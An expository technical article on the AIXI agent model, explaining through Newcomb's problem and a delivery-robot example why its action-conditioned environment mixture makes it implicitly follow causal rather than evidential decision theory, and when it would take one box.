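# Action-conditioned environment models and the implicit causal decision theory of AIXI-style agents

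## AIXI, Newcomb's problem and two ways to compute expected utility

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. It makes predictions using every computable explanation of its experience, giving more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and researchers use it mainly as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) describes it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

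Decision theorists broadly agree that an agent should weigh each outcome by its probability given the action, but they have long disagreed about what "given" means. Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the action as evidence about everything that correlates with it. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action brings about. The two recommend different actions when something the agent cannot see influences both what it does and what it receives. Hutter defined AIXI without reference to this dispute, but the form of AIXI's predictions usually makes it follow CDT.

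### The agent and its mixture of environments

At each time step t, AIXI sends an action aₜ to its environment, which returns a percept eₜ consisting of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has met its goal. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, including the many that will never occur.

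In this theory, an environment is a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible next percept. The notation ν(e‖a) denotes the probability that the environment ν assigns to the percepts e when the actions a are supplied as inputs. The function assigns no probability to the actions themselves. The environment need not satisfy the simplifying assumptions that textbook reinforcement learning usually makes. The next percept may depend on something that happened a thousand steps ago, and the environment may contain traps from which the agent can never recover.

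The agent does not know which environment it faces, so it considers all the computable ones at once. Each environment ν starts with a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The weighted sum is a Bayesian mixture, ξ:

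$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

Here e₁:ₜ and a₁:ₜ are the percepts and actions from step 1 to step t. The agent learns by Bayes' rule. After each new percept, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the percept, then rescales the weights. The mixture therefore comes to resemble the environments that predicted well.

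Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, need only one line to define AIXI: it is the optimal policy in the mixture environment ξ. Written out for an agent at step t with history h, which cares about rewards up to step m and discounts the reward at step k by a factor γₖ, the rule is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big[\gamma_t r_t+\cdots+\gamma_m r_m\big]\;\xi(e_{t:m}\mid h,a_{t:m})$$

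The sums average over percepts, which the agent does not control, and the maximisations choose its actions. Because the two alternate, each later action can depend on the percepts received before it. An action that yields little reward now can still score well if it helps the agent tell environments apart, because this improves its later choices. AIXI therefore explores without any separate instruction to do so.

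The position of the mixture in this formula matters because AIXI has one policy for all the environments it considers possible. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) puts the sum over environments further to the left, outside the later maximisations. Taken literally, that version lets the agent fit its later actions to each environment separately, as though it would find out which one it is in. Leike proved that a value computed this way is an upper bound on what the agent can expect, and that the two are not equal in general.

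AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other policy has a higher expected reward over all computable environments, weighted as above. In any particular environment, another agent may well do better. The guarantee also depends heavily on the weights, which change with the programming language used to measure Kolmogorov complexity. For any computable policy whose expected reward does not get too close to zero, Leike constructed a language whose "dogmatic" weights make AIXI follow that policy.

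AIXI is also uncomputable. Leike showed that no program can even produce a series of guesses that always eventually settles on AIXI's action, although such programs exist for agents whose expected reward is within any chosen positive margin of AIXI's. Practical approximations restrict the class of environments or search only part of the tree of future actions and percepts.

In this set-up, the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model; other writers call such an agent Cartesian. The model is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go. A robot, however, runs on hardware that is part of the world it acts on, and other parts of that world may contain information about how the robot works. AIXI cannot represent itself as part of its environment even in principle because, as Genewein and colleagues note,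 its hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not.

### Two boxes

Newcomb's problem concerns an agent whose environment contains information about it. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A being has already predicted the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this and has enormous confidence in the being's power to predict its choices.

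| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes relies on dominance, the principle that an agent should choose an option if it is better in every possible state of the world. In the table, the second row is 1,000 dollars higher than the first in each column. The money is already in the box or it is not, and the agent's choice can't change that.

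Dominance reasoning gives absurd results when the action affects which column obtains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. His argument ignores the effect of studying on whether he passes. The two-boxer does not seem to make this mistake, because the prediction has already been made.

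The case for one-boxing starts from expected payoffs. Suppose the being predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time. An agent who takes only the opaque box then has a 99 per cent chance of getting a million dollars, so its expected payoff is 990,000 dollars. An agent who takes both boxes has a 99 per cent chance of finding the opaque one empty, so its expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000, or 11,000 dollars (Slate, *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002). One-boxing therefore has ninety times the expected payoff.

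Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that 31 per cent of respondents to the 2020 survey of the profession favoured one box. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 39 per cent favoured two boxes, the causal answer. It also reports that, among the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73 per cent favoured two boxes and 21 per cent favoured one.

### Conditioning and intervening

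Both arguments average the payoffs in the same table. They differ in the probabilities that they attach to the columns, and a small causal model shows where the difference comes from. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, a paper that first appeared in 2015, describe a single decision with three variables: a hidden state s, an action a and a percept e. The hidden state is a fact that the agent cannot see and that may influence both of the others. Arrows run from s to a, from s to e and from a to e, and the joint probability splits into one factor for each variable, given whatever points at it:

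$$P(s,a,e)=P(s)\,P(a\mid s)\,P(e\mid s,a)$$

In Newcomb's problem, s is the content of the opaque box, "full" or "empty". P(s) is the agent's belief about that content before it deliberates, and P(e | s, a) is the payoff table. P(a | s) reflects the predictor's accuracy, since the agent probably takes one box if the opaque box is full and two if it is empty. The arrow from s to a stands in for whatever facts about the agent the predictor read before filling the box, because the money itself does not influence the choice. The model includes those facts in the hidden state.

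There are two ways to ask this model about an action. Conditioning treats the action as something the agent has learned. By Bayes' rule, P(s | a) is proportional to P(s)P(a | s), so the middle factor tells the agent about the box. Intervening treats the action as something set from outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this is do(a), and the rule for computing it is mechanical. Take the product of factors, delete the one that belongs to the variable being set, and put the chosen value wherever that variable appears in the factors that remain. With P(a | s) gone, what is left is

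$$P(s,e\mid do(a))=P(s)\,P(e\mid s,a)$$

and the probability of the hidden state is P(s), exactly as before. If a stranger forced the agent's hand on the toss of a coin, the resulting choice would carry no news about what the predictor had foreseen. The do-operator computes probabilities as if every action were like that.

The effect of an intervention depends on the direction of the causal arrows as well as on the probabilities. Suppose the predictor cheats by filling the box after seeing the choice, and occasionally makes a mistake. The joint probabilities of actions and box contents could be identical to those in the original story. But the arrow now runs from a to s, so the factor for s is P(s | a), and deleting the factor for a leaves it unchanged. Intervening and conditioning therefore agree, and the causal theorist takes one box. Everitt and colleagues define the do-operator only for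 a distribution that comes with a causal graph because the distribution alone doesn't determine the effect of an intervention.

With a utility u(e) for each percept, the two decision theories come down to two formulas. EDT picks the action that maximises

$$\sum_{e}u(e)\sum_{s}P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)$$

and CDT picks the action that maximises

$$\sum_{e}u(e)\sum_{s}P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

The two calculations differ only in the last factor. EDT weights hidden states by their probability given the action, while CDT uses their probability without conditioning on the action.

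The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave EDT its standard form. CDT came later and has several versions. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed that the agent should use the probability of a conditional such as "if I were to take one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing". Since the choice does not affect the prediction, that probability is just the probability that the being predicted one-boxing. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea and distinguished an action's value as good news from its effectiveness in getting what the agent wants. Brian Skyrms's version does not use conditionals. The agent lists the factors outside its influence, computes the action's expected utility under each possible combination of them, and averages the results using the unconditional probabilities of the combinations. Everitt and colleagues adopt this version, which gives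 the second formula above when the hidden state is the factor outside the agent's influence.

The two theories disagree only where the action is evidence about a hidden state s that it does not cause, so that P(s | a) differs from P(s). This can happen without a supernatural predictor. Everitt and colleagues mention employers who judge whether an applicant is trustworthy, and software whose source code the predictor has read. Similarly, in medical examples, a disease may cause both a craving and a later symptom, so giving in to the craving is evidence that the symptom will appear but does not cause it.

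### The sums for a single choice

Let the agent begin with even odds on the box, P(full) = P(empty) = 0.5, and let the predictor's error rate be ε = 0.01. So P(one box | full) = P(two boxes | empty) = 0.99. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{full}\mid\text{one box})=\frac{0.5\times 0.99}{0.5\times 0.99+0.5\times 0.01}=0.99$$

and, by the same route, P(full | two boxes) = 0.01. EDT uses these two figures. CDT uses 0.5 for both actions.

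| | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 |
| Two boxes | 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000 |

EDT favors one-boxing by a wide margin, while CDT favors two-boxing by exactly the $1,000 in the transparent box. Neither result depends much on the particular numbers. If the agent starts with probability p that the opaque box is full, CDT values one-boxing at 1,000,000p and two-boxing at 1,000,000p + 1,000. The difference is the same for every p, which restates the dominance argument in terms of expected utility. The predictor's accuracy doesn't enter CDT's calculation because the do-operator deleted the factor that contained it.

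EDT's choice depends on the predictor's accuracy, but accuracy only slightly better than chance is enough to favour one-boxing. If the box is initially as likely to be full as empty, one-boxing wins when (1 − ε) × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + ε × 1,000,000, i.e. when ε is below 0.4995. With a predictor who is right 50.1 per cent of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of 501,000 dollars and two-boxing 500,000. Whatever the starting odds, EDT takes one box whenever P(full | one box) exceeds P(full | two boxes) by more than a thousandth, the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

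The appendix to Everitt and colleagues' paper contains two slips that readers may notice when checking these figures. The calculation for the one-shot problem gives the causal value of two-boxing as 500,500. The correct sum is 500 + 500,500 = 501,000, which is the figure in the tables for the paper's later examples. The calculation also gives the evidential threshold as ε < 49.95, which makes sense only as a percentage. Neither slip changes the choices.

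### Savage's framework and the empty slot

The statistician Leonard Savage gave expected utility theory one of its classic formulations. In the form that Everitt and colleagues use, the agent has a probability distribution Pₐ over percepts for each available act a, and it chooses the act that maximises

$$\sum_{e}P_a(e)\,u(e)$$

This formula does not specify where Pₐ comes from. That hardly matters for a chess program, because the position on the board does not depend on hidden facts about the program's next move. In Newcomb's problem, the two candidates for Pₐ give different results. Setting Pₐ to P(· | a) gives EDT, with a 0.99 chance of a million after one-boxing, whereas setting it to P(· | do(a)) gives CDT, with a chance of 0.5. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the framework cannot properly express the problem until someone specifies which distribution to use.

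Everitt and colleagues name the general formula after Savage, but his own definition was less neutral because it specified how to compute Pₐ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Savage added up the unconditional probabilities of the states in which the act leads to the outcome. If the states are "full" and "empty", this procedure recommends taking both boxes whatever the agent believes about the opaque one. Causal decision theorists have built on it ever since.

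However, the unconditional rule gives the causal answer only if the agent describes the world in suitable states. If the states are instead that the prediction is correct, with probability 0.99, or mistaken, with probability 0.01, then one-boxing pays 1,000,000 in the first state and nothing in the second, while two-boxing pays 1,000 and 1,001,000. Neither act dominates, and the unconditional rule gives one-boxing an expected utility of 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000. A causal theorist will reasonably object that correctness is not a proper state, because with the box already filled, the agent's choice determines whether the prediction was correct. But this objection is itself a causal judgement, which someone must make before applying the formula.

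AIXI fits the general formula closely, because its mixture ξ returns a distribution over percepts for each possible action, as Pₐ requires. Hutter's definition uses only programs that take actions as inputs, with weights updated by experience, and has no hidden state, causal graph or do-operator. AIXI's choice in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on the probability ξ assigns to a full box when the action is "one box". That probability could be near 0.99, or it could be the same as for "two boxes".

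## Environment models that take actions as inputs

The probability that ξ assigns to a full box depends on which environments have the most weight. All the environments share a format that Hutter set out in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, where he considers the probability that the environment "reacts with" certain percepts "if provided with" certain actions. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes the actions as arriving on a separate input channel, so AIXI learns to predict only the percepts.

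### The chronological condition

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, give a compact definition. Suppose someone writes down an endless sequence of actions in advance. An environment ν takes this sequence as input and returns a probability for every finite sequence of percepts. It is chronological if the percepts up to step t depend only on the actions up to step t:

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:\infty})=\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:\infty})\quad\text{whenever}\quad a_{1:t}=a'_{1:t}$$

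*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) states the condition that an action has no effect on earlier perceptions. The notation ν(e₁:ₜ‖a₁:ₜ) can therefore leave out actions after aₜ. The percept eₜ comes after aₜ, so it may depend on aₜ and on everything before it.

The probabilities may add up to less than one, because some programs run forever without producing another percept. Mathematicians call a function that allows for this shortfall a semimeasure, so the full name for ν is a chronological semimeasure. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the requirement as

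$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\;\ge\;\sum_{e_{t+1}}\nu(e_{1:t+1}\,\|\,a_{1:t+1})$$

for every possible next action. If no program stalls, the two sides are equal. Adding up the probabilities of the next percept then gives the same total whichever action comes next.

The probability of a single percept is a ratio. With h for the history before step t,

$$\nu(e_t\mid h,a_t)=\frac{\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}$$

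Only the percepts in this expression have probabilities, although it looks like an ordinary conditional probability. Leike and Hutter use the older name "conditional semimeasure" but warn that it is misleading, because ν is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts.

### A two-by-two example

Imagine a delivery robot at a fork in a corridor. It goes left or right, and then finds the way either clear or blocked by a second robot. One hypothesis is that the second robot goes left with probability 0.8. As an action-conditioned model, the hypothesis looks like this:

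| Action supplied | Blocked | Clear | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

A joint model also needs a probability for the first robot's own action. Suppose that both robots run the same software, so the first robot goes left with probability 0.8 too. Multiplying each row by the probability of its action gives the joint model:

| Action taken | Blocked | Clear | Row total |
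|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Right | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

The four entries of the joint model add up to 1, whereas those of the action-conditioned model add up to 2. Over t steps with two actions, the action-conditioned total is 2ᵗ. Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI's mixture is therefore not even a semimeasure when treated as a function of the whole history.

The joint model also supports inferences about the action. If we know only that the first robot found its way blocked, the probability that it went left is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. Calculating this with the action-conditioned model would also require a probability for going left.

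### How AIXI predicts the next percept

AIXI's prediction follows from the definition of the mixture. Write w(ν) for the starting weight 2^(−K(ν)). The probability of the next percept is the mixture's probability for all the percepts up to step t, divided by its probability for those before step t. Each environment's contribution to the numerator splits into a factor for the past and a factor for the next percept:

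$$\xi(e_t\mid h,a_t)=\frac{\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}=\frac{\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})\,\nu(e_t\mid h,a_t)}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}$$

Collecting everything that concerns the past into one weight gives

$$\xi(e_t\mid h,a_t)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(e_t\mid h,a_t),\qquad w(\nu\mid h)=w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}$$

The current action aₜ appears only in the last factor of the prediction, where each environment uses it as an input. It does not appear in the weights, because they depend on the probability each environment assigns to past percepts, and the chronological condition prevents that probability from depending on the current action. Past actions appear in the weights only as inputs that help determine how well each environment predicted the percepts that followed.

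Once the percept arrives, the weights change:

$$w(\nu\mid h\,a_t e_t)=w(\nu\mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e_t\mid h,a_t)}{\xi(e_t\mid h,a_t)}$$

An environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did. The formula does not include the probability of the action.

Suppose the robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one that the second robot goes left with probability 0.8 and the other that it goes right with probability 0.8. An AIXI-style robot expects to find the left-hand way blocked with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and likewise the right. Choosing left leaves both weights at 0.5. If the robot then finds the way blocked, the weight of the left-going hypothesis rises to 0.8, and if it finds the way clear, that weight falls to 0.2.

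Hutter's 2005 book contains an alternative mixture, which Wyeth and Hutter interpret as an attempt to update in advance on actions the agent intends to take. They report an unpublished result that this mixture does not satisfy the chronological condition.

### The factor that AIXI leaves out

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents whose hypotheses are joint models, which they call universes. Such an agent has a mixture ρ of joint models λ and applies Bayes' rule twice at each step, once for its own action and once for the percept. After the action, the weights become

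$$w(\lambda\mid h\,a_t)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a_t\mid h)}{\rho(a_t\mid h)}$$

and the prediction is

$$\rho(e_t\mid h,a_t)=\sum_{\lambda}w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a_t\mid h)}{\rho(a_t\mid h)}\,\lambda(e_t\mid h,a_t)$$

This differs from AIXI's prediction only in the fraction in the middle. It is above one for hypotheses that gave the action a higher probability than the mixture did, and below one for those that gave it a lower probability. Wyeth and Hutter derive a similar reweighting for a universal joint mixture, but their printed formula for the new weights omits the prior weight, which the derivation requires.

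For the robot, let each hypothesis now describe the software that both machines run. Under the first hypothesis, the software goes left with probability 0.8, and under the second, it goes right with probability 0.8. The table shows the weight of the first hypothesis at each stage.

| Stage | Action-conditioned mixture | Joint mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Before moving | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After choosing left | 0.5 | 0.8 |
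| After choosing left and finding the way blocked | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| After choosing left and finding the way clear | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With the joint mixture, a robot that chooses left expects to find the way blocked with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and by symmetry it expects the same if it chooses right. It has concluded that the other robot probably makes decisions the same way. If the two robots do share software, 0.68 is the better forecast, because they will choose the same side 68 per cent of the time.

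AIXI implicitly follows causal decision theory (CDT) because its predictions lack the fraction that separates them from the joint mixture's. EDT weights hidden states by P(s | a), which by Bayes' rule equals P(s) × P(a | s)/P(a), while CDT uses P(s) alone. If the hypothesis λ is treated as the hidden state s, the missing fraction is P(a | s)/P(a). The do-operator removes the corresponding factor from a joint model, but AIXI's environments never contained it. Meulemans and colleagues accordingly describe CDT, applied to a joint mixture, as updating beliefs on percepts but not on actions.

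AIXI omits the fraction for past actions as well as for the present one. The sequential causal rule of Everitt and colleagues intervenes only on the next action and still counts past actions as evidence. A robot that went left yesterday and found the way clear would start today with a weight of 0.5 on the left-going hypothesis under their rule, and 0.2 under AIXI's. The two rules agree on an agent's first decision because there are no past actions yet.

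### Environments as dependency hypotheses

Causal decision theorists had already found a way to calculate expected utility without a do-operator. David Lewis (1981) used what he called dependency hypotheses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each one fully specifies which of the things that matter to the agent are affected by its present action, and how. The agent averages an act's value over the hypotheses K, weighting each by its unconditional probability P(K). In the robot's case, "the second robot is on the left" determines the outcome of either choice, so it serves as a dependency hypothesis.

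Brian Skyrms (1982) allowed for chance within each hypothesis. In his formula, K is a full specification of the factors outside the agent's influence, and C is a possible specification of those within it:

$$\sum_{K}P(K)\sum_{C}P(C\mid K,A)\,u(C,K,A)$$

For a single decision, AIXI's expected reward has the same form:

$$\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)\,u(e)$$

Each environment ν corresponds to K, its current weight to P(K), and its percept probabilities to P(C | K, A). In both formulas, the outer weights do not depend on the act. According to the encyclopedia, Lewis and Skyrms build causality into the states of the world, which makes special causal probabilities unnecessary. AIXI's mixture does not need them for the same reason, provided that its environments describe causal dependence.

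A dependency hypothesis is by definition about causation, but a program belongs to AIXI's class if it turns actions and past percepts into probabilities in chronological order, however it arrives at them. A program that returns a million whenever the input is "one box" qualifies, even if a prediction made the day before caused the million.

Dependency hypotheses are also mutually exclusive, and exactly one is true. By contrast, AIXI's class contains many programs that make identical predictions, as well as environments that average over several possibilities, including, as Leike and Hutter note, ξ itself. A single environment of this kind can contain uncertainty that Lewis would spread over several hypotheses. So AIXI's calculation always has the form of a causal expectation, but whether it is one depends on the environments that have most of the weight.

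### Moving between joint models and environments

Wyeth and Hutter define two maps that make it possible to compare the formats directly. The map they call "dual" combines an environment ν with a policy π to make a joint model. It multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the environment's probability for each percept:

$$\mathrm{dual}(\nu,\pi)(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_k)\,\nu(e_k\mid h_k,a_k)$$

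where hₖ is the history before step k. The robot's joint table came from its action-conditioned table in just this way.

The map called "env" goes in the other direction. It takes a joint model λ, keeps the conditional probabilities of the percepts and discards those of the actions:

$$\mathrm{env}(\lambda)(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\lambda(e_k\mid h_k,a_k)$$

For the robot, this means dividing each row of the joint table by its total. This restores the original table, since 0.64/0.8 = 0.8 and 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. The map is defined only if every history has positive probability, because conditioning on an action with probability zero is undefined.

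Any joint model, including a mixture of joint models, therefore splits into a policy and an environment. The decision theory depends on whether one mixes the hypotheses before or after extracting the environments. If the robot extracts an environment from each of its two joint models and then mixes them with equal weights, it predicts "blocked" with probability 0.5. If it mixes the joint models first and then extracts an environment, it predicts 0.68, because the action can change the weights before extraction removes the action probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues also give a counterexample to the idea that splitting each joint model separately will produce an equivalent agent.

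An environment extracted from a joint model may lie outside AIXI's class. Environments in that class are lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can produce estimates of their probabilities that rise towards the true values. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that an environment extracted from a lower semicomputable joint model can lack this property, although they have no clean example. Simple computable environments, such as the robot's table, do not raise this problem.

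### When conditioning and intervening agree

A joint model doesn't always lead to evidential predictions. Suppose that the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent, so the weight of each pair is a product, ω(π)w(ν). The probability of a history under the resulting joint mixture is then itself a product of two sums:

$$\Big[\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi)\,\pi(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{<t})\Big]\Big[\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\Big]$$

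Here π(a‖e) is the probability that the policy produces those actions when the percepts are supplied as inputs. To predict the next percept, divide this expression by the probability of the history up to and including aₜ. The policy bracket is the same in both and cancels:

$$\frac{\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}=\xi(e_t\mid h,a_t)$$

Wyeth and Hutter state that the environment extracted from the independent joint mixture equals AIXI's own mixture up to a constant factor. The constant allows for different choices of prior weights, and with the same weights the match is exact. Under the independent joint mixture, an action is evidence about the agent's policy but not about its environment, so conditioning on the action produces the same prediction as intervening on it.

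In the robot example, if the two robots run unrelated software and each is equally likely to be left-going or right-going, the four combinations each have a prior weight of 0.25. Choosing left raises the total weight of the two combinations in which the first robot is left-going from 0.5 to 0.8. But whichever type the first robot is, the second is still equally likely to be either type, so the probability that the way is blocked remains 0.5.

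Treating the policy and the environment as independent is a strong assumption when simpler hypotheses get more weight. Suppose the first robot's program takes 1,000 bits to describe and the second robot runs a copy. A prior that weights the policy and the environment separately counts those bits twice, so the pair gets a weight of at most about 2^(−2000). A prior over joint models counts them once and adds a few bits for the instruction to copy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a universal prior over joint models, the policy always carries some information about the environment. An agent with such a prior therefore has some reason to treat its actions as evidence about the environment even before it has observed anything.

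Wyeth argues that the two priors differ less than they seem to, at least for programs that can consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult it. In that setting, the universal joint mixture and the product of separate mixtures assign every history the same probability up to a constant factor. Wyeth concludes that the choice between them is an inductive bias, which experience can correct in either direction.

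However, agreement up to a constant factor guarantees little about a single decision. The probabilities that the robot's coupled and independent priors assign to each one-step history differ by a factor of less than 1.6, yet one prior predicts "blocked" with probability 0.68 and the other with probability 0.5. In Newcomb's problem, EDT prefers one-boxing if the probability of a full box is more than a thousandth higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. An agent that meets the predictor only once may have no chance to correct its bias before choosing.

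### An action-conditioned model that favours one box

An action-conditioned model can lead an agent to one-box. In Everitt and colleagues' joint model of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, and the predictor errs 1 per cent of the time. The environment model extracted from this joint model keeps the conditional probabilities that EDT uses. If the input is "one box", the agent receives a million with probability 0.99 and nothing with probability 0.01. If it is "two boxes", the agent receives 1,000 with probability 0.99 and 1,001,000 with probability 0.01.

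This extracted environment assigns no probability to either action. It is chronological because the agent sees the contents of the opaque box only after it chooses. If the agent saw them beforehand, they would be part of an earlier percept, and no chronological model could make them depend on the choice. A short program can compute the environment, so it belongs to AIXI's class and starts with a positive weight.

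The class also includes an environment in which the opaque box is always full and another in which it is always empty, whatever the agent does. The table gives the expected payoffs in each environment and in an even mixture of these two.

| Model | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Always full | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Always empty | 0 | 1,000 |
| Even mixture of "always full" and "always empty" | 500,000 | 501,000 |
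| Environment extracted from the joint model | 990,000 | 11,000 |

The last two rows come from the same joint model. In the even mixture, the hypotheses differ in the hidden contents of the box, and the choice cannot change the hypotheses' weights. In the extracted environment, the contents are random within a single hypothesis that takes the action as an input, so the action can change the odds.

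Everitt and colleagues describe the same step in causal terms. They merge all the hidden states of a model into one, which leaves the probabilities of actions and percepts unchanged. Their sequential causal rule then agrees with the action-evidential rule, because an action can't give evidence about the hidden state when there is only one. They consider how a modeller should divide uncertainty between hidden states and chance to be an open question.

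Meulemans and colleagues accept that an ordinary agent can always imitate an agent with a joint mixture if its only hypothesis is the extracted environment. They object that the imitation obscures a difference in beliefs, because the ordinary agent is certain of its environment, whereas the original agent is uncertain which of many joint models is true. This difference can affect behaviour if an agent uses its uncertainty to explore, for instance by picking a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acting as though it were true. An agent that simply maximises expected reward makes the same choices under either description.

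An action-conditioned mixture can contain both kinds of environment. Wyeth and Hutter construct one by extracting an environment from every joint model in a universal class and mixing the results. They remark that this mixture seems to give some weight to both causal and evidential decision theory, while updating those weights by causal standards, on percepts alone. AIXI's own class can also include the extracted Newcomb environment alongside "always full" and "always empty", so using models that take actions as inputs does not by itself force AIXI to take two boxes.

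## When AIXI takes two boxes and when it takes one

AIXI's choice depends on how much weight it gives three kinds of program when it chooses. In "always full" and "always empty" programs, the box's contents don't depend on the action. In an "action-following" program, the box is full if the action is "one box" and empty if it is "two boxes".

### The threshold of one in a thousand

| Kind of program | One box | Two boxes | Advantage of one box |
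|---|---|---|---|
| Always full | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | −1,000 |
| Always empty | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Action-following | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | +999,000 |

Let the current weights of these programs be w_F, w_E and w_A, adding up to one. The following calculation is original, and it needs only the table and AIXI's rule of maximising expected reward. One-boxing has an expected reward of 1,000,000(w_F + w_A), and two-boxing has 1,000,000w_F + 1,000. The difference is

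$$1{,}000{,}000\,w_A-1{,}000$$

so AIXI takes one box when w_A is above 1/1000. The division of the remaining weight between "always full" and "always empty" makes no difference.

A weight of 1/1000 corresponds to about ten bits of program length. Suppose AIXI weighs an action-following program against a single "always empty" program, and both have predicted its experience equally well. If the action-following program is nine bits longer, its odds are 1 to 512 and AIXI takes one box, but if it is ten bits longer, its odds are 1 to 1,024 and AIXI takes both. This margin depends on the prizes. If the transparent box held one dollar instead of a thousand, the action-following program could be up to nineteen bits longer and AIXI would still take one box.

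An imperfect predictor changes the threshold only slightly. If the content matches the action with probability 0.99, the action-following weight must exceed 1/980.

A "contrary" program, which fills the box if the input is "two boxes" and leaves it empty if the input is "one box", has a larger effect. Its weight counts against one-boxing almost exactly as much as the action-following weight counts in favour, so the condition for one-boxing becomes w_A − w_C > 1/1000. The two programs differ by little more than a "not". Before AIXI has any relevant evidence, their weights may largely cancel out, or either may outweigh the other, depending on the programming language used to measure their length.

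### Playing the game many times

AIXI can play repeatedly without discovering that one-boxing pays. If it takes both boxes every time, it finds the opaque box empty every time. The first round rules out "always full", but "always empty" and "action-following" both predict every result with certainty, so their relative weights never change.

To learn more, AIXI has to take one box at least once. Suppose that N rounds remain, that only "always empty" and "action-following" are still in play, and that the second has weight q. If the box turns out to be full, AIXI will take one box from then on and collect 1,000,000N in total. If it is empty, AIXI loses 1,000 on the trial and then earns 1,000 in each of the other N − 1 rounds. Never trying earns 1,000N. The trial therefore pays when

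$$q\cdot 1{,}000{,}000N+(1-q)\cdot 1{,}000(N-1)>1{,}000N,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\frac{1}{999N+1}$$

This calculation is original too. The table gives the threshold for games of different lengths.

| Rounds left | Weight needed for a trial | Equivalent in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1,000 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 1/9,991 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 1/99,901 | 16.6 |
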